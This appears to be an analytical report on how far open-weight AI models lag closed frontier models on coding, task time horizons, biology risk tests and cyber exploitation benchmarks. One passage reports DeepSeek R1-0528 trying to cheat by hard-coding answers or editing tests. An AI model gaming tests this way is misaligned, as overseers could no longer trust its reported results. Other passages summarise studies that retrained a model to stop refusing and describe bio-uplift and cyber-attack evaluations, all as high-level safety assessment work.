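CAISI ran every model in the same agent software, a simple loop of reasoning and acting from the UK AI Security Institute's evaluation toolkit. It limited each model to one million tokens per PortBench task and half a million per SWE-bench task, weighting some kinds of token more than others. A model trained with different software could lose more points under these conditions. V4 Pro scored 7 points below its developer's SWE-bench figure and Opus 4.6 scored only 2 below, which suggests that the setup lowered V4 Pro's score by about five points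 more than Opus 4.6's. An effect of that size would leave most of the PortBench gap unexplained.

Unfamiliarity seems the most likely main cause, with weaker performance on long tasks adding to it. Repeating PortBench with other agent software and a larger budget would help test this. The closed models' scores also show that the two skills can improve at different rates. Between Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.8, Anthropic gained 8 points on SWE-bench Verified but less than one point on PortBench.

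Like the ARC-AGI-2 scores, CAISI's PortBench scores give only a minimum lag. That minimum is 2.6 months for V4 Pro and 4.3 months for GLM-5.2, counted from the release of Opus 4.6.

Lambert expected in February 2026 that open models would lag by six to nine months overall but stay closest in coding, because public code is plentiful and programs can check the results. The SWE-bench scores support his view, but the PortBench scores suggest that the lag is smaller only for familiar kinds of coding.

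### Time horizons

METR measures the length of task that a model can complete, in human working time. It pays skilled programmers and other specialists to attempt its tasks, and for most tasks it takes the geometric mean of their successful times as the task's length. It then fits a curve to each model's results, which can be written as

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}}$$

where $t$ is the time a person needs, $h$ is the model's time horizon and $\beta$ determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When $t=h$, the model has a 50% chance. DeepSeek-R1 has a horizon of 27 minutes, and it reaches 80% reliability only on tasks of about four minutes. Those two figures imply that $\beta$ is about 0.76 and that R1 would complete roughly 35% of one-hour tasks. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, the horizon describes how hard the tasks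 are, and agents usually finish them several times faster than people.

In June 2025, METR published horizons for six DeepSeek and Qwen models, after running each one eight times on 131 tasks. It concluded that DeepSeek's mid-2025 models were about as capable as frontier models from late 2024. The table adds Kimi K2 Thinking, whose 58 minutes come from a reader's comment on *How far behind are open models?*

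| Open-weight model | Release date | Horizon | Last frontier model it passed | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 26, 2024 | 18 minutes | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, June 2024 (18 minutes) | 6.2 months |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 20, 2025 | 27 minutes | o1-preview, September 2024 (22 minutes) | 4.3 months |
| DeepSeek R1-0528 | May 28, 2025 | 31 minutes | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, October 2024 (29 minutes) | 7.2 months |
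| Kimi K2 Thinking | November 6, 2025 | 58 minutes | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 (54 minutes) | 8.4 months |

The pace of progress gives a rough check on the last row. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, about 2.4 times that of Kimi K2 Thinking, or 1.2 doublings. Frontier horizons double about every four months, so Kimi K2 Thinking was about five months of progress behind GPT-5. GPT-5 was already three months old when the Kimi model was released, and the total of eight months agrees well with the table.

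Performance on agent tasks also took longer to replicate in the GPT-4 era. Qwen2-72B passed GPT-4 on the ECI in June 2024, but its horizon was 2.2 minutes, compared with 5.4 for GPT-4. DeepSeek-V3 was the first open-weight model in METR's data to pass GPT-4's horizon, 21 months after GPT-4 was announced. The data don't include Llama 3.1 405B.

The individual lags are very uncertain. METR's range for R1-0528 is 13 to 64 minutes, which covers frontier models released 3 to 11 months earlier. METR also spent only about one working day per model trying to get its best performance, less than it had spent on some closed models. R1-0528 tried to cheat in 15 of its 1,048 runs, mostly by hard-coding expected answers or editing the tests. METR counted these runs as failures, but they were too few to change the result much.

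The same proportional increase in time horizon represents different amounts of progress at different task lengths. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than those that take 2 minutes. Above 30 minutes, difficulty rises steadily. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. The horizons of DeepSeek's early models were rising through this easier range, where a small improvement in ability produces a large increase in the horizon.

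*How to game the METR plot* points out that only 14 of METR's tasks were between one and four hours long, the range where the frontier advanced in 2025, and warns against using them to compare open and closed models. Errors in the human completion times matter less for the lag. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that a plausible systematic error could move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but an error that moved every model's horizon by the same factor would leave their order, and hence the lag, unchanged.

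Some people argue that users can close the gap by running a cheap open-weight model more than once. If a model completes a given task with probability $p$, at least one of $n$ independent attempts succeeds with probability

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

so two attempts raise a 50% chance to 75%. On this basis, louismegatron, in *louismegatron's Shortform*, estimated that Chinese models could match the leading American ones by running twice, and still cost less. But the user needs a way to tell which attempt worked, and more attempts don't help with a task the model always fails. METR found that GPT-5 always failed about a third of the tasks near its horizon and always completed another third.

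METR's log of new measurements lists no open-weight model between Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025 and the last entry in May 2026. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) explains that METR re-estimated only 14 of its 33 models when it moved to a larger set of tasks in January, and louismegatron found no Chinese model among those 14. The estimate of a lag of about eight months is therefore a year old.

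### GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3

More recently, SemiAnalysis compared open and closed models on four tests of agents: Terminal-Bench 2.1, the software engineering test DeepSWE, and two tests of web research and banking tasks. It ran most of the tests itself. Kimi K2.6 passed Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months, and GLM-5.2 passed GPT-5.2 after six.

SemiAnalysis concludes that the time open models need to catch up has halved with each generation of AI. Its comparison uses an earlier generation in which R1-0528 took 8.5 months to match o1-preview. The conclusion depends on treating Opus 4.5 as the start of the latest generation. GPT-5.2 came out less than three weeks later and did better on the same tests. If the latest generation starts with GPT-5.2 instead, the catch-up time fell from 8.5 months to six, which is well short of halving.

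The next table gives results from Z.ai's model card *GLM-5.3*. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on August 14, 2026, two months after GLM-5.2, and made it by further training the same base model.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.3 | Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 81.0% | 88.3% | 88.2% | 85.0% | 88.0% | 88.8% |
| DeepSWE 1.1 | 46.2% | 67.5% | 66.9% | 58.0% | 69.7% | 72.7% |

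On Terminal-Bench 2.1, the two newer open-weight models were level with the best closed ones, but open-weight models trailed on the harder Terminal-Bench 3.0. GLM-5.2 scored 81% on the older version and 4.6% on the newer one. GLM-5.3 improved substantially on that, scoring 28.3%, but was still behind the two best closed models in Z.ai's comparison, which scored about 34% and 35%.

Z.ai ran GLM-5.3 in Claude Code at its highest reasoning level, with up to six hours per task on Terminal-Bench 2.1 and ten on version 3.0. These generous conditions make the results hard to compare with CAISI's.

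Outside rankings support much of what Z.ai reported. KrASIA reports that FrontierSWE ranked GLM-5.3 second, behind Fable 5, and GLM-5.2 fifth. GLM-5.3's average rank across the projects was 4.50, compared with 2.88 for Fable 5. GLM-5.2 also came second in a public ranking of web development, according to *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*. Interconnects' *GLM-5.2 is the step change for open agents* describes it as the only open model competing with OpenAI's and Anthropic's latest on another agent ranking. There, GLM-5.2 at full effort matched Opus 4.8 with reasoning switched off. But GLM-5.2 scored 42% on PortBench, so a model can do well in such rankings and still fall far behind on a private test.

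Kimi K3 has less independent evidence of this kind. *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works* reports that it beat every other open-weight model in outside tests of coding and agent tasks, and trailed only a few closed models on most of them. UK AISI and CAISI evaluated it together, but ran only selected cyber tests because of how they had to host such a large model, so their report has no PortBench score. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) acknowledges that the model's overall performance trails Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Kimi K3 may score higher than Fable 5 on SemiAnalysis's four tests, but the firm's staff still prefer Fable for daily work, which they attribute partly to Anthropic's better software and partly to the limits of benchmarks.

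### The frontier in late 2026

Moonshot opened its service for Kimi K3.1 Pro, a further-trained version of Kimi K3, on October 23, 2026. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) confirmed the release of the weights on November 5. In *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, Maier (2026) wrote that Moonshot reported 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0 and that outsiders couldn't check the company's figures until the weights came out.

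Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, reports that the model was about level with Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra in Moonshot's own tests. Artificial Analysis gave it 55 points on its general index, which put an open-weight model ahead of most of the leading closed models. Opus 5.5 had 58, while GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 4 Argon all had 53. However, the index covers more than coding, and GLM-5.2 had also looked much closer to the frontier on it than on PortBench.

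On long tasks, the best closed models are now far ahead of any open-weight model METR measured in 2025. METR published its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on November 20. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), the update found that GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of tasks frontier models can complete doubles every 3.6 months. METR had to add much longer tasks because its older set gave unreliable results above 16 hours. For example, Understanding AI reported that METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 ranged from 5 to 66 hours.

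At this pace, a lag of a few months makes a large difference to the work a model can do. If the best open-weight model were five months behind GPT-6 Astra, its horizon would be roughly 15 hours instead of 40, a factor of about 2.6.

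## Biology: from the laboratories' 2025 risk thresholds to open-weight models

In mid-2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a model after their tests failed to rule out that it could help novices make biological weapons. Open-weight models have since scored far above human experts on written biology tests, and the best estimate of their lag on a virology test is about five months. It is much less clear when they became as useful to an attacker as those two closed models, because both companies relied partly on trials and expert judgements that have few counterparts for open-weight models.

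### Anthropic's ASL-3 and OpenAI's "High"

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 under its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) standard. A model reaches the ASL-3 threshold if it can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and then use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The baseline is what such people could do with the tools of 2023. The standard added programs that monitor conversations in real time and block a narrow range of dangerous content, along with more than 100 security controls against theft of the weights. Anthropic acknowledged in *Activating ASL3 Protections* that it had not yet determined whether Opus 4 needed these protections.

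The most important evidence was a trial that Anthropic described in the model's system card. Groups of eight to ten participants had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, and the consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans.

| Group | Average score | Compared with the control group |
|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 25% ± 13 | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 42% ± 11 | 1.70 times |
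| Claude Opus 4, safeguards removed | 63% ± 13 | 2.53 times |

Anthropic had decided beforehand that a ratio of up to 2.8 was acceptable and that a ratio of five would mean significant additional risk. Opus 4's ratio was slightly below 2.8. With a control score of 25%, a ratio of 2.8 corresponds to a score of 70%, which is well within the margin of error of Opus 4's score. A ratio of five would have required a score of 125%, so by that measure the trial could not have confirmed that the model was dangerous. Every participant's plan also contained critical failures.

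Other tests had mixed results. On two long agentic virology tasks, Opus 4 scored 0.83 and 0.72. Anthropic treated scores below 0.5 as reassuring and scores above 0.8 as a sign that a model had crossed the threshold. Deloitte's specialists found substantially increased risk in some parts of the process and continuing errors in others. Written questions contributed little to the decision. Opus 4 beat experts on 17 of 33 questions about biological weapons, one fewer than its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 3.7.

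OpenAI's equivalent threshold is "High" capability, which means that a model could meaningfully help a novice create a known biological threat. OpenAI first applied the classification to ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can browse the web and operate a computer. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), dated July 17, acknowledges that the company had no definitive evidence that the agent could give such help. Earlier models had already been close to the threshold, and OpenAI reasoned that a series of seemingly minor improvements could push a model past it.

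All the models OpenAI tested beat the 63% scored by a PhD-level expert at the 80th percentile on questions about tacit knowledge, the know-how people usually pick up by doing the work. None reached the 80% that experts achieved by consensus. Every model scored below the median expert's 42% at correcting faulty laboratory protocols. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, found that ChatGPT agent was roughly as good as o3 overall but better at tasks that required combining many sources. On ten hard questions of this kind, the agent answered four correctly and o3 averaged 1.5.

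OpenAI also asked seven outside experts to try the model. They thought inexperienced users would still need practical laboratory skills, and that some of the model's mistakes could set even a semi-experienced person back by months.

Bengio and colleagues note that other companies took similar precautions in 2025. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5* system card, the company also treated that model's reasoning version as High, and OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 August Update* shows that it was still using the classification for new models a year later. Because the original decisions were precautionary, their dates mark when two companies became worried rather than a measured ability that a later model could be shown to match.

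### Scores on expert tests

Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) contains the fullest comparison of open-weight models in biology. It was published with Beam, the company's first open-weight model. Reflection AI ran 13 open-weight models three times each on SecureBio's tests of laboratory methods and troubleshooting, including the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT).

| Test | Text questions | Human experts | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Kimi K3 | Best open-weight model |
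|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCT | 107 | 21.1% | 52% | 50.5% | GLM-5.2, 56.4% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 100 | about 31% | – | 60% | Beam, 61% |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 200 | about 33% | – | 59.3% | Kimi K3, 59.3% |
| World-Class Biology | 96 | about 14% | 38.2% | 47.9% | Kimi K3, 47.9% |

The scoring makes the experts look worse than they are. In the first three tests, a question typically lists between four and ten statements, and the test-taker must pick all the correct ones and none of the others. If someone judges each statement correctly with probability $q$, and the judgements are independent, the chance of getting a question with $k$ statements right is

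$$q^k$$

On questions with six statements, all of which must be judged correctly, a person who is right on each statement 77% of the time would score 21%, and a model that is right 90% of the time would score 53%. V4 Pro's lead over the experts on the VCT could therefore come from a fairly modest advantage on each statement.

Reflection AI tested no closed models, so any estimate of the lag must combine its results with scores from other sources. TakeoverBench's *Biological weapons development*, a page that tracks such results, lists a VCT score of 48% for Claude Opus 4.5. *RSP Evaluations*, a summary of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports 48.3% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 57.4% for Mythos Preview. The table also includes two comparisons on other SecureBio tests.

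| Closed model | Open-weight model that matched it | Test | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3, April 2025 | gpt-oss-120b after harmful retraining, August 2025 | Average of four SecureBio tests | about 4 months |
| ChatGPT agent, July 2025 | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | DNA design task | at most 11 months |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | Kimi K2.6, April 2026 | VCT | 4.9 months |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | Kimi K2.6, April 2026 | VCT | 2.4 months |
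| Claude Mythos Preview | None of the 13 by November 2026 | VCT | – |

The 4.9-month figure is a better estimate of the VCT lag than the 2.4-month one, because Opus 4.5 scored almost the same as Opus 4.6 and came out first. The true lag could be longer, since a model from OpenAI or Google may have reached 48% before Opus 4.5 did. It could also be shorter if Kimi K2.5 or Kimi K2 Thinking, which Reflection AI didn't test, had already reached that level.

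The versions of the test also differ. Anthropic used questions with images, whereas Reflection AI used only the text questions from a version released in July 2026. Experts averaged about the same on both (22.1% and 21.1%), but models may not. With 107 questions, a score near 50% also has a margin of error of up to nine points, so GLM-5.2's 56.4% is statistically tied with Mythos Preview's 57.4% and barely distinguishable from Kimi K2.6's 50.5%.

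The VCT may also no longer track progress well. Kimi K3 scored exactly the same as Kimi K2.6, although it is considerably more capable overall. Reflection AI counted refusals as wrong answers on this test, so refusing more often could have lowered Kimi K3's score, but it led the 13 models on two of the other three tests.

These scores don't show when open-weight models reached either threshold. Anthropic said only that Opus 4 did slightly better on the VCT than Sonnet 3.7, which had already beaten the experts. Comparing overall ability gives a rough estimate. CAISI rated V4 Pro about level with GPT-5, whose reasoning version OpenAI classified as High. If V4 Pro was as capable in biology as it was overall, an open-weight model had reached the level of a High model by April 2026, nine months after ChatGPT agent. This may have happened sooner, because V4 Pro was stronger in science than in most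 other areas.

### OpenAI's worst-case study of gpt-oss

An open-weight model's score at release can understate its risk, because users can train the model further. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) therefore proposes setting danger thresholds at a lower measured capability for open-weight models than for closed ones. How much lower depends on how much capability further training can add, which OpenAI tried to find out before it released gpt-oss.

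Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, acted as a technically skilled attacker with millions of dollars' worth of computing, but not enough to build a model like gpt-oss-120b from scratch. They rewarded gpt-oss-120b for complying with unsafe requests until it refused almost nothing, and found that this need not reduce its general ability. They then trained it on biology questions and web search, and compared it with a version of o3 that didn't refuse.

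The retrained model scored one point higher than o3 on OpenAI's tacit knowledge test and lower on OpenAI's other biology tests. On SecureBio's four tests it was about level with o3 on average, and 3 to 5 points ahead of DeepSeek R1-0528 with web access. It was far worse than experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols, even though the researchers had created training data for that skill. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's internal safety group concluded that the model remained below High.

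The original gpt-oss-120b was already close to the frontier on some tests. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, a paper from August 2026, reports that it was 1.2 percentage points behind OpenAI's leading closed model on tacit knowledge and troubleshooting. DeepSeek R1-0528 and Kimi K2 did about as well.

Wallace and colleagues tested gpt-oss unusually thoroughly, but they didn't retrain the other open-weight models or give them the same tools. They acknowledge that this underestimates the worst those models could do. If so, gpt-oss added even less to what attackers already had than the study suggests. The comparison with o3 is less reassuring. OpenAI classified o3 as below High, but SecureBio found that ChatGPT agent, which OpenAI classified as High, was roughly level with o3 on many tasks. A retrained gpt-oss was therefore probably close to the High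 threshold too.

OpenAI also weighed whether gpt-oss was more dangerous than the open-weight models people could already download. Reflection AI took the same approach with Beam and rated its biological risk as "Limited", meaning it does not materially add to the risk from comparable open-weight models. This comparison makes sense for a single release, since withholding Beam would not have removed Kimi K3 from the internet. But a series of releases could cross a dangerous threshold without any one of them adding much. OpenAI had used that argument to justify extra safeguards for ChatGPT agent.

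### DeepSeek, Kimi and GLM in 2026

CAISI's biology findings on Chinese models concern their safeguards. In its July 2026 assessment, CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than the American models it tested, though less often than other Chinese models. CAISI graded whether the model complied and how much relevant detail it gave, but did not check whether the answers were correct. The result does not measure biological capability, because a wrong answer could count as fully compliant.

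Reflection AI found a similar pattern when it tested models on 398 high-risk biology requests. Beam refused 64.6% of them and gpt-oss-120b refused 61.3%, while none of the DeepSeek, Kimi or GLM models refused more than 35.9%. These differences matter most for people who use a model without retraining it.

Comparisons are more informative about capability when they test open and closed models under the same conditions. *BioStudyBench* (2026) does this for ordinary biomedical research, using 25 tasks based on studies published after the models' training data ended. Given data and tools, the four closed models passed an average of 89% of the tasks, and the four open-weight models passed an average of 70%. The best open-weight model, GLM-5.3, passed 81.3%, compared with 94.7% for GPT-6 Astra.

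The averages exaggerate the gap somewhat, because the open-weight group includes a small model with 27 billion parameters. Still, GLM-5.3 was 12 to 13 points behind three of the four closed models. This suggests that open-weight models are further behind at analysing data than the VCT scores imply. Nobody can convert the gap into months, because there are no scores for older closed models. The tasks are also harmless research and not close to weapons work.

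### Trials with people

A high score on a written test doesn't establish that a model would help someone succeed in a laboratory. People still need materials, equipment and manual skill, and they have to notice when an experiment has gone wrong. Anthropic found that experts disagree about how much of a barrier tacit knowledge is. Shortly after the release of Opus 4, Ho and Berg asked in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* how well the AI laboratories' tests capture the danger from amateurs.

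Trials with people come closer to answering this, but they are expensive and few developers have published any. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (July 2025) listed a reported trial for only one of seven leading developers, Anthropic. In a later Anthropic virology trial, summarized in *RSP Evaluations*, average scores ranged from 0.27 for the control group to 0.68 for people using Mythos Preview as an agent. Plans made with Mythos Preview had an average of 4.3 critical failures, compared with 6.6 for plans made with Opus 4.6.

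Reflection AI's trial is one of the few with open-weight models. Its 20 participants, who had no scientific education, had five hours to write a laboratory plan involving a dangerous virus. Ten used an early version of Beam and ten used Kimi K3. A specialist graded the plans against 14 criteria.

| | Beam | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean score | 0.4 | 6.6 |
| Median score | 0 | 0 |
| Participants who scored zero | 9 of 10 | 8 of 10 |

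One Kimi K3 user scored 56 points, about 85% of that group's total. Reflection AI concluded that neither model gives novices material help, but the trial can't support this because it had no group working without AI and could measure only the difference between the two models. Ten people per model is also too few to rule out occasional successes, and the thresholds are meant to cover even a single capable, persistent user. The participant who scored 56 might be such a user, or might have done well without Kimi K3.

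We can't estimate a lag by comparing this trial with Anthropic's either, because the tasks and graders were different. Anthropic's control group had up to two days and averaged 25%, while most people in Reflection AI's trial scored zero even with a model's help. A useful comparison would give similar participants the same task and randomly assign them Opus 4, a recent open-weight model or no model.

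Both trials assessed written plans. Anthropic says such trials provide substantially weaker evidence than realistic conditions would, and it has funded longer studies of laboratory skill. Reflection AI is in the early stages of laboratory trials for more capable models.

Secrecy makes the lag even harder to estimate. Anthropic shares some of its thresholds and results only with outside testing partners because they are sensitive. A detailed account of where a model succeeds could help an attacker, but withholding it means outsiders often can't tell whether an open-weight model has matched the results that mattered most. In cyber security, by contrast, CAISI publishes scores for open and closed models on the same tests.

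### Filtering dangerous material out of training data

Developers can also try to keep a capability out of an open-weight model by removing dangerous material from its training data. Someone who retrains a model to stop refusing can use what it learned in training, but has to supply any knowledge it didn't learn. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), an update from that November, cites evidence that filtering can prevent misuse of open-weight models more robustly, but describes safeguards for such models as immature overall.

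OpenAI filtered hazardous biological material out of gpt-oss's training data and cut several biology-related datasets roughly in half. To measure the effect of the cut, Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model of similar general ability whose biology data had not been halved. They trained both models to stop refusing. The two then performed similarly on biology tests, so halving the data had no substantial effect.

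This is weak evidence against filtering in general. Half of the material in those datasets remained, and a model may need only a few good explanations of a topic to learn it. The two models also differed in other ways, so the comparison didn't isolate the effect of the filter for hazardous content. Wallace and colleagues found it encouraging that if extra biology text makes so little difference, an attacker may not gain much by training gpt-oss on more of it.

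Filtering training data strictly enough to reduce the risk could make a model worse at legitimate work, because the knowledge needed to troubleshoot an experiment with a dangerous virus overlaps heavily with what vaccine researchers use. An agent with web access can also look up some of what its training data lacked. OpenAI had already found that browsing substantially improves scores on its biological risk tests, so the researchers trained gpt-oss to search.

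Filtering also protects only models whose developers choose to do it. Reflection AI removed personal data and explicit content from Beam's training text, but put off filters tailored to individual harms until future models. Beam later scored highest of the 13 open-weight models on the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test.

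## Claude Mythos Preview and GLM-5.3: replicating cyber capability

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, and gave it only to selected organizations because it was so good at attacking software. Four months later, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, an open-weight model that roughly matched Mythos Preview at turning known software flaws into working exploits, meaning code that uses a flaw to make a program do what an attacker wants. GLM-5.3 was further behind at carrying out complete attacks. Most estimates of open-weight models' lag in cyber capability during 2026 are between four and seven months.

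### From April to August 2026

*Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk* (Chmura, 2026) reports that Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from commercial release and launched Project Glasswing, which lets defenders use the model to secure important software.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Months since April 7 |
|---|---|---|
| April 7 | Anthropic announces Mythos Preview | 0 |
| June 16 | Z.ai publishes the weights of GLM-5.2 | 2.3 |
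| July 16 | Moonshot releases Kimi K3 as a service | 3.3 |
| July 27 | Moonshot's deadline for publishing Kimi K3's weights | 3.6 |
| August 14 | Z.ai announces GLM-5.3 | 4.2 |
| About August 28 | Z.ai publishes the weights of GLM-5.3 | 4.7 |

The public couldn't buy access to Mythos Preview, so the lag has to be measured from its announcement. GLM-5.3 was announced 4.2 months later, and anyone could download it after about 4.7 months. These are true lags only if GLM-5.3 reached Mythos Preview's level, and the evidence for that varies a lot from test to test.

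Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) separates the skill of finding a flaw from the skill of exploiting it. To measure exploitation, Epoch AI combined about 15 tests into a cyber version of its capability index. On this index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5, released 16 days after Mythos Preview was announced, was about three months ahead. Some people thought the two models were equal because several early comparisons used an unfinished version of Mythos Preview.

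It is less clear how much better Mythos Preview was at finding flaws. Defenders found far more flaws once they had it, but they were also spending far more on looking, and earlier models were already good at finding them. Other developers therefore mainly had to replicate its ability to exploit flaws.

Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the old trend. If open-weight developers had been five months behind that trend and kept improving at its pace, they would have needed about a year to match Mythos Preview.

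### GLM-5.2 and the tests of June and July

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* covers the two strongest open-weight candidates of the spring, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2. Its two kinds of test give different lags.

The first is a set of 70 short tasks, such as analysing a program without its source code or breaking weak encryption. AISI rates 18 as suitable for technical people without security training, 25 for apprentices, 19 for practitioners and eight for experts with at least ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts per task. GLM-5.2 did about as well at all four difficulty levels as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, the best models of four months earlier. V4 Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

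The second, called The Last Ones, is a simulated attack on a company network of about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps, and AISI estimates an expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. Each model got ten runs of up to 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 but then stalled, and finished level with Opus 4.5, which was released just under seven months before it. V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is seven months older and was never at the cyber frontier, so V4 Pro's lag on this test must be more than seven months.

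AISI puts the lag of recent open-weight models at four to seven months, compared with six to ten for those released between January and September 2025. It gives less weight to the simulated networks because it has only a few of them. A model may also fail to progress through a network because it can't keep to a long plan, even if it has the hacking skill for the next step. The networks have no defenders, which makes every model look more dangerous than it would be against a well-run company. AISI made no special effort to improve the open-weight models' performance, so it probably underestimates them slightly.

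CAISI reached a similar result with other tests. It rated GLM-5.2's cyber ability as similar to that of Opus 4.6, which gives a lag of 4.3 months. The tests were CTF-Archive, a set of 285 difficult puzzles from a university's security training site, and ExploitBench, which researchers at Carnegie Mellon University built from 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. In ExploitBench, the model gets a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that fixes the flaw, and has to build the most powerful exploit it can. It earns up to 16 points per flaw, with full marks for making V8 run arbitrary code.

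Both evaluations put GLM-5.2 well below Mythos Preview. In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 scored 21% on ExploitBench and 39% on CTF-Archive, while Mythos Preview scored 57% and 66%. AISI warned that its estimate of four to seven months didn't predict whether open-weight models would replicate April's jumps in capability.

The open-weight models were also cheaper to use. At the developers' list prices, a full run on the simulated network cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4 Pro. AISI paid $12.50 per task for Opus 4.5 and $0.28 for V4 Pro on short tasks that both models always solved. The same budget would therefore cover more than 40 attempts with V4 Pro for each one with Opus 4.5.

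### Kimi K3

Kimi K3 was the next candidate. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it better than GLM-5.2 but significantly below the newest closed models.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Most cyber-capable closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench, average score | 24% | 32% | – |
| ExploitBench, full successes | – | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
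| The Last Ones, average step reached (of 32) | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |
| The Last Ones, runs completed | – | 1 of 10 | 6 and 7 of 10 |

Kimi K3 completed the whole network attack in The Last Ones once but never fully exploited V8. The Last Ones has deliberate weaknesses, while Google's engineers have spent years hardening V8. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself if someone directed it to and gave it initial access.

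They didn't convert these results into months. On ExploitBench, Kimi K3 scored higher than GLM-5.2, which matched the February frontier, but lower than the late-April model GPT-5.5, which CAISI had measured at 41%. That suggests a lag of three to five months, but a single test with 41 tasks can't support a more precise estimate.

### GLM-5.3 on ExploitBench

GLM-5.3 came out less than a month after Kimi K3 and scored much higher on ExploitBench. Three organizations have published average scores for it. *GLM-5.3* reports Z.ai's score. The other two are in 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026), a Japanese news report on an October evaluation by Japan's AI Safety Institute.

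| Evaluator | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | Closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z.ai, three rounds combined | 24.4% | 54.4% | Opus 4.8 40.0%, Claude Fable 5 78.0%, GPT-5.6 Sol 76.5% |
| Japan's AI Safety Institute, one try per task | 21.0% | 52.1% | Opus 4.8 32.6% |
| CAISI | 21.4% | about 61%, best of three tries | Opus 4.8 38.1%, GPT-5.5 40.7%, Mythos Preview 57.2% |

CAISI tested GLM-5.3 in September and the other models in July, and may have scored them differently, so its figures don't prove that GLM-5.3 beat Mythos Preview. But all three evaluators agree that Z.ai more than doubled its score in two months, and that GLM-5.3 passed Opus 4.8.

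Japan's institute nearly reported the opposite because its first run used the wrong settings. In that run, GLM-5.3 averaged 0.61 points out of 16, far below GLM-5.2's 2.80. The institute found in the logs that the model had never submitted anything for grading in 32 of the 41 tasks. It changed three settings that control how the test software handles the model's reasoning, and the average rose to 8.34. GLM-5.3 then reached the top level on eight tasks, compared with one for Opus 4.8 and none for GLM-5.2. The second run cost about $679 at list prices, or less than $17 per task. Evaluators who are new to an open-weight model could easily make a similar mistake and greatly overestimate the lag.

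The closest direct comparison with Mythos Preview comes from Anthropic. In *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report that GLM-5.3 fully succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts on ExploitBench (12%) and Mythos Preview in 56 of 410 (14%). The difference of 1.5 percentage points is not statistically significant. Its margin of error would be about 4.6 points if the attempts were independent, and the real margin is wider because each model tried the same 41 flaws many times.

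Both rates are far below the 20 full successes in 41 that UK AISI and CAISI reported for the best closed models in July. Newer models, more tries per task or different settings could each explain the gap, so full successes are only comparable within one evaluator's tests.

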